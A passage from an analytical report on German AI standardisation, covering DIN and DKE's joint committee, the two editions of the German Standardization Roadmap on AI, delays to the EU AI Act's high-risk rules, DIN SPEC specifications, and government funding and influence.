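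DIN also contributes staff time. In 2025 NIA's office supported JTC 21's working groups on individual projects. The office also runs the secretariat of JTC 13, the European committee for cybersecurity and data protection. JTC 21 has a joint group on the cybersecurity of AI, probably with JTC 13. If so, the secretariat gives Germany a second connection to that subject. In 2025 DIN had a funding gap, and NIA's steering committee considered giving up the JTC 13 secretariat. NIA raised the problem in the German Strategy Forum for Standardisation, and more funding followed.

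### When the high-risk rules apply

The delays contributed to a change in the law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act on 8 July 2026. The regulation's second recital lists the late standards as one reason why compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and law enforcement, now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws now apply from 2 August 2028.

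The new dates give the joint committee more time, but the standards have to be finished well before December 2027. Providers need time to redesign their systems and documents to fit the final standards, and the Commission has to assess each standard first. EN 18286 was cited about three months after its adoption. A longer or more disputed standard could take more time.

Germany's 2026 implementing law deals with enforcement and leaves writing standards to DIN and DKE. The government's draft gave the leading role to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, but left other authorities responsible for many products they already supervise. If a German provider relies on EN 18286, one of these authorities would have to show that the provider's quality management falls short of Article 17.

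## The Roadmap, national specifications and government policy

Most of the joint committee's work concerns drafts from abroad. The German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence, which a much larger group wrote for the federal economics ministry, lists the AI standards Germany wants. The joint committee carries out some of the Roadmap's recommendations, and other standards committees, temporary groups and research projects work on the rest.

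### Who wrote the Roadmap

The federal government's AI strategy of November 2018 has twelve fields of action. The tenth, "Setting Standards", provides for a joint project with DIN to write a roadmap. DIN and DKE launched the work at the economics ministry on 16 October 2019. DIN (2019) reported that the AI researcher Wolfgang Wahlster expected the Roadmap to list existing standards and rank the missing ones by urgency.

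Wahlster led the twenty-person steering group for the first edition. The group met six times in 2020 and agreed on the final recommendations by consensus with the heads of the seven working groups. DIN and DKE's *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) credits 185 authors and 88 other participants. The work took seven months and more than 60 meetings, according to DIN's *Normungsroadmap Künstliche Intelligenz* (2021).

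In May 2021 the Coordination Group on AI Standardisation and Conformity replaced the steering group. It has a mandate from the federal ministries for economics, research and labour, and it had 17 members when the second edition came out. Participants included Wahlster, the heads of DIN and DKE, and people from IBM, Bosch, the trade union IG Metall and the TÜV association. The group set the direction of the second edition and took responsibility for getting the recommendations carried out.

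DIN and DKE's *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) drew on more than 570 experts, about five times the joint committee's membership in 2023. The experts worked entirely online. Apparently, about half came from companies and about 2% from trade unions.

| | First edition | Second edition |
|---|---|---|
| Published | November 2020 | December 2022 |
| Experts | About 300 | More than 570 |
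| Topics | Basic topics, ethics, quality and certification, IT security, industrial automation, mobility and logistics, medicine | Basic topics, security and safety, testing and certification, sociotechnical systems, industrial automation, mobility, medicine, financial services, energy and environment |
| Needs | 78 | 116 |
| Main recommendations | Data reference models; a basic security standard; a quick check for ethically critical systems; a national testing programme called "Trusted AI"; analysis of use cases | A general certification programme; data infrastructure and quality; humans as part of the system; assessment of medical AI that keeps learning; safe AI in mobility; shared data standards and modelling for sustainability |

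An early DIN diagram shows the Roadmap groups and the committee as separate bodies that exchange views on what standards Germany needs, but some people worked in both. Peter Deussen of Microsoft Deutschland and Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug of the company neurocat co-led the Roadmap's group on basic topics. Deussen now chairs the joint committee, and Seyerlein-Klug is joint head of its applications group. Tarek Besold, the committee's chair in 2023, was at DEKRA DIGITAL when he joined the experts who supported the Coordination Group. Daniel Loevenich of the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) co-led the Roadmap's work on testing and certification and led the committee's former group on AI quality.

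This overlap probably made it easier for the committee to take up the Roadmap's ideas. In 2023 the committee also had an ad hoc group for the Roadmap's recommendations and another for a "criticality matrix" and taxonomy (DIN, 2023). The second group's work seems close to the proposal in the Roadmap's first edition for a quick check of which AI systems could endanger basic rights.

### Why DIN counts 122 needs and DKE 116

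DKE's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization Roadmap* (2022) gives the second edition's totals as 116 needs and six recommendations. DIN's *Umsetzung der Handlungsbedarfe der zweiten Ausgabe der Deutschen Normungsroadmap KI* (2024), a brochure on how far DIN has carried out the Roadmap, gives the number of needs as 122.

The brochure doesn't comment on the difference, but its breakdown explains it. DIN assigns 88 needs to standards work, 14 to research and 9 to lawmakers, and classes 5 as general notes. Those add up to 116, and the six main recommendations bring the total to 122. (Elsewhere the brochure describes the six recommendations as additional to the 122, which doesn't fit its own figures.)

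DIN's *Umsetzung der Handlungsbedarfe der ersten Ausgabe der Deutschen Normungsroadmap KI* (2024) counts the first edition in the same way, adding five recommendations to 78 needs for a total of 83.

### What happened to the first recommendation

The second edition's first recommendation was a "horizontal" certification programme, which would cover any use of AI, from hiring tools to cameras that inspect welds. The Roadmap made this its top priority because a company's claim that its AI is trustworthy means little without good tests.

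They wanted the programme to cover products, AI systems and management systems, with agreed criteria and test methods. They asked the federal government to pay for three things:

- a certification procedure that fits the existing rules for accrediting certifiers
- research on unsolved problems, such as how to measure uncertainty in neural networks and how to combine the results of separate tests
- the standards work itself, including money for experts to attend meetings.

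They also proposed that the national standards organisations and the BSI run the programme together.

DIN revised its brochure several times in 2024. In April, it assigned the recommendation to the joint committee and listed one project, the draft of ISO/IEC 42006. By July, it had removed the committee's name and kept only the draft. It added a project called AICRIS in October and made no further change in the December version. Removing the name probably made little practical difference, because the committee's foundational standards group is responsible for ISO/IEC 42006 in Germany.

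The German draft of ISO/IEC 42006 from July 2026 is progress on a small part of the Roadmap's recommendations. Its rules for certifiers can help customers trust that an auditor is competent, but they don't provide a way to test whether a hiring tool works reliably. It is unclear what AICRIS produced, or whether the government set up the programme with the BSI.

It is also hard to credit the Roadmap with ISO/IEC 42006. Certifiers in every country need rules for auditing against ISO/IEC 42001, so SC 42 would probably have written the standard anyway. DIN's lists show which projects fit a recommendation, not whether the recommendation caused them. Until July 2024, for example, DIN listed ISO 14040 under the sixth recommendation, although this general standard on environmental life-cycle assessment dates from 2006, long before either edition of the Roadmap. DIN had removed it from the list by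 October.

Other recommendations show less. The third, on treating humans as part of the system, went to DIN's ergonomics committee, and in December 2024 the only entry was that the committee was discussing it. DIN assigned the first edition's recommendation on data reference models to the joint committee in the brochure of February 2024 but named no standard or project. (A data reference model is a common structure that lets different companies' AI systems exchange data.)

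### How much DIN has carried out

In the latest published count, from 4 December 2024, the share of needs fully met was probably 19%, or about 17 of the 88 that DIN assigned to standards work. DIN's chart does not make clear that this figure means "met". That reading is an inference from the figure's steady rise over the year, from 10% in April to 15% in July and 18% in October, as one would expect for finished work.

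That is a modest share two years after publication, but standards normally take two to three years to develop. DIN was also addressing or preparing to address other needs, and had decided not to pursue a few.

The Roadmap also aimed to bring more AI experts into standards work. More than 900 people registered for the January 2023 event that opened this phase, according to DIN's *Implementation of Results (Roadmap 2nd edition)* (2023). By December 2024, DIN had recruited 346 experts, up from 247 in April. Large companies apparently supplied 109 of them, more than any other group.

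The Roadmap widened participation, but only 85 of the 346 newcomers joined standards committees. The other 261 joined DIN SPEC projects, ad hoc groups and "user circles" on subjects such as foundation models and how to apply the AI Act, and these groups don't decide how Germany votes.

DIN also lists new committees among the Roadmap's results. Two of them, the committee on AI in medicine and the group on natural language processing, follow shared groups of SC 42. A third deals with AI in non-destructive testing, such as looking for cracks in a part without damaging it. If the Roadmap did lead to these committees, it moved some German AI work outside the joint committee.

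There is no sign of a third edition, although DIN and DKE described the Roadmap as a living document that they would update regularly. A paper that DIN apparently wrote in late 2025 mentions two AI roadmaps and requests continued funding, but does not propose another roadmap. The government has since started a different kind of roadmap. Hightech Agenda Deutschland's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (May 2026) sets milestones for the economic value of AI, computing and other capacities, innovation, and AI in health care.

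### DIN SPEC documents and DIN/TS 92004

Many of the projects in DIN's brochure are DIN SPEC documents, which don't have to come from a standards committee. A company, university or research project can propose one to DIN. DIN then publishes a business plan, and interested organisations form a temporary group that disbands once the document is published. The document names its authors. The process is quick, but the group doesn't need to represent everyone with an interest in the subject, so a DIN SPEC may reflect the views of a few organisations.

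DIN SPEC 92001, a series on life-cycle processes and quality requirements for AI, came about in this way. The first part sets out a general model of AI quality, the second covers robustness, and the third covers explainability, meaning whether people can understand how a system reached its result. A manufacturer could use the series to decide what to check at each stage, from design to operation.

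By contrast, the joint committee's group on AI quality and testing wrote DIN/TS 92004, the technical specification (TS) on sorting AI risks. It seems to have been published by October 2024, when DIN's brochure began linking to it in the shop of DIN's publishing house. Because a committee group wrote it, it was subject to the rule that committees must balance the interested groups. It therefore has a somewhat better claim to represent German opinion than DIN SPEC 92001, though it didn't need the consensus required for a full standard.

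DIN/TS 92004 was also more likely than DIN SPEC 92001 to be taken up internationally, since, according to DIN, NIA writes national standards essentially only to prepare international proposals. DIN's *Normen und Standards*, the paper from about late 2025, presents DIN/TS 92004 as a way to make German approaches to AI visible worldwide. But neither that paper nor the brochures name an international or European project that used either document. German experts may have taken ideas from them into SC 42 or JTC 21, but there is no public evidence of it. The European standard on risk management, once finished, could make DIN/TS 92004 less useful to companies that mainly want to comply with the AI Act.

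Nine more AI specifications were at the business plan stage in December 2024:

- DIN SPEC 92006 on requirements for AI testing tools
- DIN SPEC 91512-1 on the fairness of AI in finance
- DIN SPEC 91526 on knowledge graphs for language models
- DIN SPEC 91527 on monitoring AI systems while they run
- DIN SPEC 91528 on transparency requirements
- DIN SAE SPEC 91518 on describing traffic scenes for automated driving
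- three on railways, covering terminology, the conditions in which a system may operate, and human performance as a basis for specifying AI in automated trains.

These usually take three to twelve months, so most should have appeared in 2025 and any late ones in 2026. It is unclear how many did. At least one project seems to have stopped early, because DIN listed a specification on trustworthy AI for police work in July 2024 and had dropped it by October.

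### How the government takes part

The federal government can't tell the joint committee how to vote, but it can influence the work in several ways, most directly through funding. The economics ministry commissioned both editions of the Roadmap, and in 2025 its funding helped NIA found its committees on companies' digital responsibility and on resource-efficient software and AI. Officials also get free seats. The BSI used this access well, with Loevenich leading groups in both the committee and the Roadmap. The economics ministry also has a representative on NIA's executive board, which makes urgent decisions between meetings of the steering committee.

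The Coordination Group gives ministries a say in priorities, which they discuss there with industry, researchers and unions before the work reaches the standards committees. Its mandate covers all AI standardisation, but it is unclear how active the group has been since 2024.

DIN and DKE also try to influence government policy. DIN assigned nine of the needs in the Roadmap's second edition to lawmakers, and the only measures its brochure lists for these needs are a position paper and talks with German and European politicians. The Roadmap also objected to a clause in the draft AI Act that would let the European Commission write technical rules itself, known as common specifications. It says the Commission should do this only as a last resort, because such rules would compete with European standards and come from a less open process. That concern is fair, but the position also suits DIN and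 DKE, which would lose influence if the Commission wrote the rules.

The 2022 paper warned that consensus takes time and that companies would need transition periods long enough for all the standards to be ready. Nearly four years later, most of the standards were still unfinished, and the EU had postponed the rules for high-risk AI.

### The funding gap and DIN's call for more support

DIN earns most of its money by selling standards, other publications and services. The rest comes from company project funding, membership fees and public project grants. NIA considered giving up the JTC 13 secretariat in 2025 because of a funding gap that arose while DIN was changing how it pays for running European and international committees.

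NIA got extra money after it told the German Strategy Forum for Standardisation that a German cybersecurity post abroad was at risk. DIN doesn't give the amount or the source. This suggests that the Forum can help when a German post abroad is at risk, but it is weaker evidence about posts in AI.

In a paper from about late 2025, which is in the Bundestag's lobbying register, DIN argues for more support in general. DIN asks the government to keep funding AI standards work, pay for German project leaders in international bodies, and take a larger strategic part in standards and steering committees. It also wants more help for companies that send experts, especially small firms and start-ups, and would let them count the cost as research and development. It suggests that researchers should get the same credit for a standard as for a publication or patent.

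DIN has a financial interest in this, because it would receive some of the money directly and more experts would mean more standards to sell. The Roadmap has a similar problem, since DIN's chairman co-published it and it recommends in several places that the government pay for standards work.

But the case rests on more than DIN's interest. Ministries, unions and companies also helped to shape the Roadmap, which notes that civil society and researchers needed more support to take part. Small firms pay for their seats, so help with their costs could make the joint committee more balanced. Funding DIN's secretariats and project leaders would improve the balance less, though it might give Germany more influence abroad.
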